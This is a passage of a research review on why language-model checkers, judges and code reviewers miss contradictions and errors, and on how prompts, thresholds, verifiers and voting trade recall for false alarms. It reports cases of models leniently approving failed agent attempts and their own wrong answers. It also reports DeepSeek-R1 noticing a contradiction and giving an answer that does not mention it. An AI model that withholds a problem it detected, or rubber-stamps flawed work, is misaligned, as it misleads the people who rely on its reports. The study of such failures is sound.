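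| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent attempts | 55% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5, agent attempts | 78% | 14% | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as the typical judge because it rejected more feedback of both kinds, valid and invalid. It was no better at telling the two apart. GPT-5 was somewhat better at this than GPT-4.1 Mini, but most of the difference between those two models also comes from their criterion, meaning how readily they reject feedback.

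Judges that are reluctant to reject feedback are not always precise when they do. With only 7.5% of the feedback invalid, about a third of the typical judge's rejections would be correct, and about a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a judge with a d′ of 1.1, the criterion that gives the fewest wrong verdicts at this base rate is about 2.3, which means almost never rejecting anything. That policy is reasonable if all mistakes are equally bad, but a bad one if the judge is there to catch errors. Jain and colleagues catch more errors by letting a minority of judges veto an answer.

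The judge may approve failures because it sees the agent's work before it has worked out what success requires. Andrade and colleagues tested this by having the model write down what a good attempt would involve, given only the task and the opening screenshot, before judging the attempt. GPT-4.1 Mini went from catching 40% of the failures to catching 65%, while its rejections of successful attempts rose from 4% to 8%. Its d′ rose from 1.5 to 1.8 and its c fell from 1.0 to 0.5, so it became less biased toward approval and slightly better at telling failures from successes. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts hardly helped, because the model tended to approve the same failures each time.

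A third study shows that approval can have a different source. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. But 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing, so these models were poor at the task as well as lenient.

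The researchers looked for the reason in several ways:

- They had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without knowing who wrote them. Every model favoured its own. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's mistakes were.
- They hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it.
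- They replaced the image with a similar one. The model still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones, so its verdict often did not depend on the details of the image.

When the models solved the problem again without seeing the earlier answer, they mostly made the same mistake, even though they had no answer to agree with. Much of what looks like approval here is therefore a failure to detect the error. A model that misreads an image when answering will probably misread it again when checking. Repeating the same error may also explain why GPT-4 caught fewer mistakes in its own fact checks than in Llama 2's.

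These three studies concern faulty work, and only some of the faults are contradictions. Models also don't always tend to approve. Those that checked restaurant recommendations and linguistics statements rejected far too many correct ones. Whether a model approves or rejects too readily seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording.

The bias may come from training. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to confuse what is true with what pleases the rater. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards completing a problem over criticising it. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team tested them by training models in different ways. In code review, the low rate of flagging is partly deliberate, because developers train some review models to comment less.

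### Explaining the clash away

A model may notice that two statements seem to conflict and then find a way for both to stand. In one PCBench problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long and Mariah used a quarter of one, which would be 91 yards, but the problem also states that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 went over this repeatedly in its working and recognised the contradiction. It speculated about a misprint, then treated the quarter as a distraction and used 182 yards. Its final answer did not mention any problem.

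Here the model detected the contradiction but did not report it. Li and colleagues give individual cases but do not count them, so it is unclear how often this happens. They suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini also do this, because both reported few flaws unprompted but many when told to check.

Models gave similar explanations in other studies. When GPT-5.1 wrongly decided that two personnel policies did not contradict each other, it usually reasoned that the clauses covered different situations. The judges in the study by Andrade and colleagues gave reasons why a flawed attempt was acceptable. But these explanations are weak evidence of what caused the errors. The model may have leaned towards approval first and then produced reasons to match, in which case the charitable reading did not cause the error.

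Reading charitably is often correct, because exceptions and differences in scope resolve many apparent conflicts, as they did in the policy study once GPT-5.1 could read the surrounding clauses. A model that never read charitably would flag every rounded number and every general rule with an exception.

In Verma's study of legal citations, models mistook a shared topic for support. This is a different fault from explaining away a conflict, though the two can look the same in the model's output. In most of these cases, the model had not checked the detail that mattered, so it had no conflict to explain away.

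None of these studies tests charitable reading directly. Such a test would use pairs of texts with the same contradiction, where one text leaves room for an innocent explanation and the other explicitly rules it out. If charitable reading causes the misses, recall should be much higher on the second text, with little change in false alarms on matching texts without contradictions. Without this experiment, charitable reading reasonably describes some misses, but it is unproven as an explanation for the rest.

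### People miss contradictions too

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, had people read short paragraphs that contained contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradictions. In a later memory test, those readers often recalled only one of the statements, recalled neither, or explained the contradiction away.

Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results with the construction-integration model, a computer simulation of reading. In this model, a reader first builds a loose network of ideas from the text. Ideas that fit together then strengthen each other, and the rest fade. In their explanation, readers who miss a contradiction read normally but trust their overall interpretation or prior beliefs too much, so a statement that doesn't fit loses its influence. The simulation shows that this explanation could account for the results, but others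 might too.

Wording also affects how often human readers notice contradictions. In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, half of the contradictory sentences presented the conflicting idea as something the reader already knew ("this stability"). The others presented it as new ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Students caught 77% of the contradictions in the familiar form and 53% in the new form. The researchers propose that people compare supposedly known information with what they have read, but simply add new information to it.

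The students' confidence that they understood a text was a poor guide to whether they had noticed its contradictions. Of the 66 contradictions they missed, 45 were in texts they said they understood well or very well.

People may overlook a contradiction even when they have taken in both statements. Readers typically slow down at a sentence that contradicts earlier text, which suggests that they register the conflict at some level. But when participants in *Text validation* judged whether such sentences were consistent with the text, they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When another experiment in the same work turned the sentences into explicit questions, participants did about as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They apparently had the information they needed but did not use it until they were asked about it. Models behaved similarly in PCBench, reporting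 many more flaws when told to check.

Models may miss contradictions for different reasons than people do. A reader who forgets one of two conflicting statements cannot compare them, whereas a model has the whole text in its input and can usually quote from any part of it. The human studies therefore cannot show that a model misses contradictions because it reads like a person. They do show that people also miss contradictions, even in short texts, and they suggest experiments to try on models, such as adding irrelevant paragraphs or presenting the same conflict as old or new information.

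### Which causes lowering the threshold could help with

Search load and failures of reasoning reduce sensitivity. If a model never compares two conflicting statements, cannot work out that a map is impossible, or misreads an image in the same way twice, it has little evidence of an error, so lowering its threshold for reporting one would add mostly false alarms. There is good evidence that reasoning failures matter for the models in these tests, but the best evidence that extra text reduces sensitivity comes from studies of people.

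The tendency to carry on with the task mainly affects the criterion, or how readily a model flags a contradiction, as o4-mini's jump from 4% to 74% shows. Many of the differences between lenient and strict judges are also differences in criterion. Prompts can therefore recover some of these misses. But a tendency to approve can also hide weak sensitivity, as it did with the medical images.

Charitable reading could raise the criterion, if the model detects a conflict but needs more evidence to flag it, or lower sensitivity, if the model produces an explanation that makes a real contradiction look like an innocent one. How often it causes misses is still conjecture. So are the suggestions that training models to please users or finish tasks makes them approve the text they check, and that models and people miss contradictions for the same reasons.

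## Prompts, thresholds and repeated passes: experiments that shift the balance

When a strict threshold causes the misses, the person running the check can often reduce them by rewording the prompt, lowering a numerical cut-off, splitting the check into smaller questions, or running it several times and combining the verdicts. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on errors in general rather than on contradictions alone. Usually the checker flagged more real errors but also more sound text. A few changes were much more useful because they made the checker better at telling faulty text from sound text.

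### Small changes in wording

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, 12 models judged the chatbot answers in ReaLMistake using four versions of the same question. In two versions, the model had to detect errors in the answer, and in the other two it had to evaluate the answer and decide whether it was valid. The versions also differed in which of the two verdicts they listed first. All four defined an error as a failure to follow any of the instructions the chatbot had received.

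Asking for errors instead of validity raised recall by 17 percentage points on average. Listing the "error" verdict first raised recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other. The effects varied between models and tasks, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 points.

The paper is inconsistent about which order of verdicts raises recall. In the main text, it is listing "error" first, but in an appendix caption, it is listing "no error" first. The main text is probably right. In a follow-up experiment that used only the prompt that asks for errors and lists "error" first, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a recall 26 points above their average for all four versions of the prompt. The wording explains only eight or nine of those points, so the order must have helped too, although the follow-up used a smaller sample of answers.

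The January 2024 version of GPT-4 gained only one to six points in the same comparison, so the wording had the least effect on one of the models with the worst recall.

Precision showed no consistent change, but false alarms probably rose along with recall in many of the weaker models. These models were hardly better than random flagging, which has the same precision however often it flags.

The researchers also tried instructing the models to read the input, read the answer, go through the requirements one by one with an explanation for each, and then choose a verdict. These instructions did not reliably improve detection. Gemini 1.0 Pro's recall fell by 14 to 47 points on all six sets of answers, and its precision rose on five of them, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. Claude 3 Opus gained 20 points of recall on GPT-4's maths problems but lost 32 on GPT-4's fact checks. The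 newer GPT-4's recall never changed by more than eight points.

The effect of a sensible-looking instruction on a particular model is therefore hard to predict. Step-by-step reasoning had similarly uneven effects in the experiment by Gokul and colleagues, where it improved detection in some models and mainly moved the threshold in others. Evaluating a prompt change therefore requires measuring false alarms as well as hits.

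### Asking for everything, or only for what matters

Newer models may react more strongly to one kind of instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* has a passage on prompts for reviewing code, which includes examples of both strict and broad instructions:

| | Strict prompt | Broad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | "only report high-severity issues" | "Report every issue you find, including ones you are uncertain about" |
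| Doubtful or minor findings | "be conservative", "don't nitpick" | Include them, because a later step will filter |
| Ratings | None requested | A confidence level and an estimated severity for each finding |

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 may follow a strict prompt more faithfully than earlier models. It investigates the code just as thoroughly but leaves out bugs it judges to be below the stated threshold. Precision typically rises, while measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic's later guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, repeats the advice to ask for every bug and filter the results in a separate pass.

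For users who want a single pass that does its own filtering, Anthropic recommends defining a concrete threshold instead of using a word like "important". For example, the prompt could ask for any bug that might cause wrong behaviour or a failed test, and exclude style and naming issues.

If this account is right, the strict prompt changes only the threshold for reporting a bug, which the model applies after it has found the bug. Anthropic gives no figures in either guide, though, and it has an obvious reason to prefer blaming strict prompts to saying that its new model misses more bugs. The claim is easy to test on code with known bugs. If it is correct, the new model should have higher recall than the old one when both get the broad prompt.

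When CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, tried Opus 4.8, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major ones from 119 to 81. Its working explanation is the same as Anthropic's, that the model takes conservative instructions literally. That only partly fits the results, because minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled, which is odd if the model was following an instruction to report only serious problems. It may have rated the same problems as less serious. The drop in critical findings is also small enough to be due to chance.

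In principle, the advice should also apply to contradictions. Asking for every apparent conflict, with a confidence rating for each, lets the reader decide which ones are clear, whereas "List only clear contradictions" leaves that decision to the model. The broader request can produce many false positives. When As Sami and colleagues asked two models for every self-contradiction in a policy, most of the flags were wrong.

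### Setting the threshold with a number

A prompt moves the threshold by an unknown amount. A program that can read a model's probabilities can set the threshold numerically. Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *GENAUDIT* for a tool that checks summaries against their source documents.

The tool's model rewrites each sentence of a summary, deleting or replacing whatever the document does not support. Every word it changes counts as a flag. The researchers tested the tool on eight language models' summaries of news articles, doctor–patient conversations and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words in these summaries were wrong. The tool flagged 40% of the wrong words, with a precision of 95%.

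To raise recall, Krishna and colleagues made the model change words it was unsure about:

1. The model writes its revised sentence. The program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in it.
2. Starting from the left, the program stops at the first token whose probability is no higher than a chosen threshold.
3. It swaps that token for the model's next most likely choice and lets the model finish the sentence from there.
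4. It compares the two versions, keeps the change at that position and discards any differences further on.
5. It moves past the change and repeats the procedure until it reaches the end of the sentence.

Suppose a summary dates a film to 2018, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to keeping that year. With a threshold of 0.5, the program leaves the year unflagged because 0.6 is above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the program force the model's second choice, perhaps 2019, and flag "2018".

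As the researchers raised this threshold from 0 towards 1, recall went from about 40% to 60% and precision fell from 95% to 40%. (A higher number here means that the tool needs *less* evidence to flag a word.) For a set of summaries with 100 wrong words, the figures work out as follows:

| | Wrong words flagged | Correct words flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced changes | 40 | 2 | 95% |
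| Many forced changes | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Difference | 20 | 88 | 19% |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to lower the threshold. Only 19% of the additional flags are correct, which means more than four false alarms for each extra error found. The 40% precision for the whole set overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold because it still includes the 40 easy finds.

However, the extra flags were much better than guesswork. Of the 108 additional words the tool flagged, 20 were wrong words, compared with about three if it had picked them at random. Forcing a rewrite also worked better than flagging every low-probability word.

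False alarms rose faster than the simple version of signal detection theory predicts. If the scores for errors and correct words followed two equally wide bell curves, shifting the threshold from the starting point would have reached 60% recall with about ten false alarms in total, but the tool raised 90. This is probably because some errors are much easier to detect than others. The tool flags the obvious ones first, but the rest are hard for the model to distinguish from correct words, so it has to flag many correct words to catch them. Contradictions also range from blatant to well hidden, so lowering the threshold may cause the same problem with them.

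These figures are based on word counts, so a made-up phrase of five words counts five times as much as a wrong date, but they are still useful for comparing models on the same summaries. GPT-4, which received four worked examples but no special training, had almost the same recall as the trained model (41%) but a precision of only 28.5%. For every 100 wrong words in the summaries, GPT-4 also flagged about 102 correct words, while the trained model flagged about two.

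Training therefore seems to have improved detection itself, which adjusting the threshold could not do. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4 tends to rephrase sentences that were fine. The comparison may also favor the trained model, because the annotators could see its suggestions when they marked the errors.

### CriticGPT and the length of a review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had studied the same problem in code. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review short programs written by ChatGPT. Each review quotes pieces of code and comments on what is wrong with each one. Reviews with more comments were more likely to include any given bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or imaginary one.

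They controlled this by searching over many possible reviews using a reward model, a second model they had trained to predict how highly human contractors would rate a review.

1. The program adds the mark that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to pick out a piece of code and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
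3. The program forces another comment onto each of the two, again with four samples each. After three such rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate reviews.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each quoted piece of code.

The size of the bonus sets the threshold. If a review with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4, a bonus of 0.1 per comment leaves the short review with the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. In the real experiments, different bonuses produced reviews with an average of two to five comments.

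The contractors compared reviews side by side, so the results are preference rates, which cannot be converted into precision and recall. As expected, a larger bonus gave more comprehensive reviews but more spurious complaints. Training had a different effect, as CriticGPT without the search caught more bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

Reviews that contractors edited after CriticGPT wrote them contained fewer spurious complaints than equally comprehensive reviews from the model alone, at any setting. The contractors acted mostly as a filter, often deleting comments and less often adding them.

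McAleese and colleagues wanted to help people rate answers for training ChatGPT, but they did not know which balance was best for this. Finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting, which was too expensive. The model is now old, and the programs it reviewed were short, but people still have to choose between a brief, reliable review and a long, thorough one.

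### One claim at a time

Another way to raise recall is to replace one large question with many small ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a program that does this to check a chatbot's response against the source document it was supposed to follow.

1. A small language model copies out the separate claims in the response. It copies them word for word, so that it does not quietly correct a mistake.
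2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. That makes 31 pieces, from the whole document down to short passages.
3. A much smaller model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each claim with each piece. It gives a probability for support, for contradiction and for neither.
4. The claim's score is its highest probability of support minus its highest probability of contradiction. The two can come from different pieces.
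5. The program combines the scores s₁ to sₙ of the n claims into one score for the response:

hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the program sets the hallucination score to 1, the maximum, instead of using the formula. It flags every response with a score above 0.5.

The formula uses a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. If three claims score 0.9 each and a fourth, which the source barely supports, scores 0.02, the hallucination score is 0.65 and the program flags the response. An ordinary average would have given 0.32 and let it pass. With nine claims at 0.9 and the same weak one, however, the hallucination score drops to 0.38 and the response passes, so only the rule about zero protects against one bad claim in a long response.

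Oukelmoun and colleagues describe that rule as a response to a confident contradiction, but the rule doesn't require confidence. If the source never mentions a claim, the probabilities of support and contradiction may both be tiny, and the program flags the whole response if the probability of contradiction is even slightly higher. A source that contradicts itself causes a related problem. If one passage strongly supports a claim and another contradicts it just as strongly, the claim's score is close to zero even though the chatbot copied it faithfully.

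HallDetect did better than other methods running on the same small models on three of four test collections. The researchers do not claim that it beats larger models. They designed it for audits, where one false statement can spoil a document, and deliberately favoured recall.

Splitting a text into claims helps detection because the model no longer has to search for the relevant statements, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole response, it will flag about 18% of sound responses with ten claims and 33% of those with twenty, assuming the mistakes are independent. Some apparent hits will also be luck, since the checker may flag a faulty response because of a claim that was fine. HallDetect records which claim it flagged and which passage it relied on, so a reader can check whether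 the flag was justified.

### Several passes over the same text

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* found that repeating a check and taking the majority verdict, a popular way to improve language models' answers, did little for error detection. In one test, the researchers took five verdicts from the same model on 50 answers from each task. GPT-4's recall on maths problems rose from 66% to 76%, and its precision also rose. On fact checks it found five of 31 mistakes instead of four, and on factual questions it found three of 28 instead of four.

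Then they combined three open models, each with all four prompts, and took the majority of the 12 verdicts. These are the results for GPT-4's fact checks, 63% of which contained a mistake:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 67.1% | 17.0% |
| Majority of 12 verdicts | 62.5% | 28.4% |

The vote failed for two reasons. The three models were hardly better than chance on this task, so there was little knowledge to combine, and two of them flagged errors so seldom that a majority for "error" was rare. On Llama 2's answers to factual questions, the models' average recall was 47%, 19% and 3%, and the majority vote found one mistake in 130.

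Requiring a majority of passes to flag a document is a demanding rule when most passes miss most errors. Suppose the invented model from earlier, with a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%, checks 1,000 documents five times each, and 40 of them contain a contradiction. The table compares the possible rules under two assumptions. In the middle column, the five verdicts on a document are independent. In the last column, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. It flags half of the contradictory documents 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and it wrongly flags 4% of the sound documents half of the time.

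| Flag a document if | Independent passes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass flags it | 16 hits, 24 false alarms | 16 hits, 24 false alarms |
| At least one of five does | 37 hits, 114 false alarms | 25 hits, 61 false alarms |
| At least two of five do | 27 hits, 6 false alarms | 20 hits, 31 false alarms |
| At least three of five do | 13 hits, no false alarms | 18 hits, 19 false alarms |

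With independent passes, the rule of two finds 11 more contradictions than a single pass and raises 18 fewer false alarms, so it improves detection as well as moving the threshold. If the model repeats its mistakes, most of that benefit disappears, and the rule finds four more contradictions than a single pass but raises seven more false alarms.

A minority veto lets a few objectors overrule the other judges, for example two out of five. Jain and colleagues caught more errors by using such a rule with their 14 lenient judges. A majority vote would have been a poor choice because a typical judge in their study rejected only 25% of the invalid feedback. If 14 such judges decided independently, a majority of at least eight would reject only about 1% of it.

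Real judges do not decide independently, and repeated passes by the same model are probably the least independent. In the studies by Andrade and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, models given a second try mostly repeated their mistakes.

Different systems seem to overlap less in the errors they find than repeated passes by the same system. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, all the systems together found 22 more of the 100 planted errors than the best one did alone, though it is unknown how many false alarms they added. A second pass is probably better done with a different model.

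The second reader can also be a person. Krishna and colleagues gave four people three minutes to find the planted errors in each news article summary. The four found 62% of the wrong words on their own and 79% when they could see the tool's suggestions. They had done best of 23 candidates in a trial, so other people might gain more from the help, or might trust the tool's mistakes too readily.

### Finding first and verifying afterwards

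The advice to report everything and filter later amounts to a procedure with two stages. A finder casts a wide net, and a verifier then looks at each flag and decides whether to keep it. Let R be the finder's recall and p its precision. If the verifier keeps a share k of the correct flags and a share q of the wrong ones, then

final recall = R × k

final precision = (p × k) / (p × k + (1 − p) × q)

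The verifier cannot raise recall above the finder's recall, R, because it checks only what the finder reported. It raises precision only if it keeps a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones (k > q). A verifier that cannot distinguish the two keeps the same share of both, so precision stays the same and recall falls.

To beat a single strict pass outright, the two stages together must produce more correct flags without producing more wrong ones, which can be difficult. For every 100 wrong words, GenAudit's strict setting produced 40 correct flags and two wrong ones, while its broad setting produced 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. A verifier working on the broad set would have to keep more than 40 of the 60 correct flags and no more than two of the 90 wrong ones.

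An imperfect verifier can still be useful. In the study of personnel policies by As Sami and colleagues, GPT-5.1 kept 76 of 81 correct flags and only five of 29 wrong ones when it could read the surrounding clauses. A verifier that did equally well on GenAudit's broad set would leave about 56 correct flags and 16 wrong ones. The broad setting would then find about 16 more errors than the strict setting and raise about 14 more false alarms. Without a verifier, it found 20 more errors and raised 88 more false alarms.

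GPT-5.1 did better in that study because it had new material to read. A verifier needs evidence that the finder did not use, or at least a closer look at the same evidence. Otherwise it is likely to accept the same false flags. For a suspected contradiction, it could look for an exception near either statement, check that both refer to the same year, or redo a sum. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its Code Review service. Several agents search a proposed change in parallel, each for a different class of problem, and a verification step then checks the suspected problems against what the code does.

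Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 tells users to remove both separate verification steps and instructions to double-check, because the model already checks its own work and the repetition only wastes tokens. The same guide recommends a separate filter for code reviews. The two recommendations are compatible if the prompt for the first pass asks for even doubtful findings, since the filter then does screening that the first pass left out.

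The verifier has its own threshold, which can undo the finder's gains. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* describes a verifier that was discarding valid findings. Making it more permissive roughly doubled the recall of the comments that reached users but also let more false positives through. Kodus, which sells code review, ran these tests itself.

Some correct findings passed the verifier but still never reached the developer. A review comment has to attach to a line in the proposed change, and Kodus' system sometimes could not match a finding to one.

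## Code reviewers in daily use: silence by design

Several large software companies now have a language model check nearly every change their programmers make, so code review is the best-documented case of models looking for errors at scale. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, the model comments on anything that looks like a bug, and the programmer decides what to do about each comment. The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies here too, although most bugs aren't contradictions. Some of these companies have publicly said they chose to miss more bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms.

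Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding system. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for comments that developers would trust. They reasoned that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, and that a reviewer can't prevent bugs if everyone ignores it.

### When a comment is worth making

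OpenAI's rule weighs the expected benefit of a comment against its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

- P(correct) is the probability that the comment describes a real problem, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it doesn't. The two add up to 1.
- C_saved is the cost that the developer avoids by fixing the problem now.
- C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, which the developer pays whether or not it is right.
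- C_false alarm is any further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless edit that breaks working code.

A comment is worth making if its value is above zero. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which that happens:

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 20. With these invented costs, the rule gives very different thresholds for different problems:

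| Suspected problem | Minutes saved if real | Value if 50% likely | Report if more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that takes the service down | 2,000 | +980 | 1.5% |
| Ordinary bug | 200 | +80 | 14% |
| Minor bug | 30 | −5 | 60% |
| Typo in a note to other programmers | 5 | −17.5 | never |

The typo isn't worth mentioning even if the model is certain of it, because checking the comment takes more time than the fix saves. OpenAI makes the same point about typos found in a personal research notebook.

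With these figures, the rule would allow about 66 false alarms to catch one bug that takes the service down, so it does not always favour silence. The case for silence depends on how much damage a false alarm does. If each one makes developers take later comments less seriously, it could lose the team 200 minutes instead of 20, and the threshold for an ordinary bug would rise from 14% to 53%. OpenAI gives no figures of its own and calls its balance "an opinionated guess". Developers can change that balance with instructions for a particular project.

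### Changing the instructions, and improving the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues gave their models instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain bugs to sharing as many findings as possible. Each instruction produced a different point on a precision-recall curve. The broadest instructions gave high recall and low precision, and the strictest gave the reverse.

Other changes improved both precision and recall. Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. With only that context, GPT-5 made many valuable comments on recent changes to open-source projects, but human graders also found many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would not have reduced false alarms, so this was a gain in sensitivity. OpenAI's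 older CriticGPT worked on simpler tasks and had no such access.

Further training made the comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Like the instructions, this training also makes the reviewer comment less, and asking for more findings may not fully undo the training's effect.

OpenAI wants the opposite balance when a checker helps train a model that writes code. The checker should then catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it also raises false alarms. The utility rule helps explain this preference, because no developer has to read the false alarms and verification therefore takes almost no effort. The checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

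False alarms still do some harm in training, because a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code. OpenAI therefore treats the two kinds of checking as separate tasks.

### What developers did with the comments

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. By October 2025 the system was also checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

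The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The figures don't show whether this is because the comments on Codex's code were wrong more often or because people were less inclined to revise code they hadn't written.

A further test suggests that bugs in Codex's code really are harder for the reviewer to find than bugs in human code. The researchers took bugs that people had already confirmed and varied how much computing the reviewer could use. It found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small computing budget, but its recall was consistently lower on Codex's code and fell faster there as the budget shrank.

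The bugs in that test came from an earlier reviewer's comments, so the test probably overstates recall, as lists compiled with a model's help tend to do. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't be used to check whether any additional findings were correct.

### Anthropic and Cloudflare

Anthropic's Code Review uses the parallel agents and verification step described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), 54% of the company's own pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before. The comparison is imperfect because output per engineer had also tripled within a year and reviewers had only been skimming many changes.

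The service flags problems more often in large changes. It finds something in 84% of those with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, compared with 31% and 0.5 for changes of under 50 lines. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. Its author said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the error.

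Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but precision could still be below 99%, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Engineers may also mistake wrong comments for right ones, or the reverse. In a talk with the same title as OpenAI's report, Trębacz described dismissing a comment at first and needing an hour of close study to see that Codex was right.

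Users can also set the threshold. In the version of Code Review that runs on a programmer's computer, the low and medium effort levels report only the findings the model is most confident in, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Higher levels have broader coverage but include less certain findings.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was more explicit about wanting few comments. Its first attempt, a simple prompt asking a model to find bugs, produced vague suggestions and reports of syntax errors that didn't exist. It then built a system of up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates and doubtful findings. Each reviewer has a list of things not to flag. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

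Cloudflare's AI code review system made 159,103 findings in 131,246 reviews over 30 days in spring 2026, or about 1.2 per review. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) calls this "deliberately low". The number of distinct problems was probably lower still, because the system repeats any unfixed finding when it reviews a change again. It is also biased towards approval, so a single warning does not block a change. Engineers overrode it in only 0.6% of the changes, so it rarely got in their way, but this rate does not measure how many bugs it let through. Cloudflare says the system struggles with subtle timing bugs and with changes that break other systems.

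### Which model to use

CodeRabbit, a vendor, has published its own tests of several models from 2026, each on about 100 known problems from pull requests. The Sol results come from *GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* (Flores and Vijay, 2026), and the Opus results from *Claude Opus 5 review* (CodeRabbit, 2026). The "X-high" setting makes the model reason for longer. The last two columns show the difference in percentage points between each model and CodeRabbit's usual mix of models in the same test.

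| Model | Known problems caught | Precision | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7% | 31.6% | +7.4 | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, x-high | 55.2% | 39.3% | −5.9 | +4.1 |

Sol finds more problems than Opus 5 but is also wrong more often. CodeRabbit warns against reading its reports as head-to-head comparisons, because the problems, prompts and judges changed between them. The usual mix alone had a precision of about 40% in the Sol test and 35% in the Opus test, so each model's change from that mix is a better guide than its raw score. Those changes show the same trade-off.

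Both precision figures measure something different from Anthropic's "less than 1%", although they look poor next to it. The Opus test counted a comment as correct only if it identified the known problem, so comments about real but unlabelled bugs probably lowered the score.

Flores and Vijay prefer a model that finds more because they think filtering out weak comments is easier than recovering a missed bug. OpenAI trained its reviewer to be selective, whereas CodeRabbit does much of the selection in the software around the model. However, Atlassian, which also makes a code reviewer, says that its early filters improved precision "albeit giving up recall".

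In September, CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, caught about 4% more of the labelled bugs than Sol and 22% more than Opus 5. On harder reviews that involved several files, the advantage grew to 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus 5. CodeRabbit gave no precision for Astra, so it isn't clear whether the model detects bugs better or just comments more freely.

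In a more independent test, Sol and Opus 5 rank in the opposite order. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of them before the change was merged, and developers found the rest later. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, ran the models in Copilot, a coding tool from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft has a stake in Copilot, but no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's model over OpenAI's.

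The default prompt encouraged the models to report only important findings, and a second prompt asked them to be comprehensive. The figures below are averages over both kinds of bug.

| Model | Bug is the top finding | Bug in top five | Findings per review | Bug in top five, comprehensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 | 64% |
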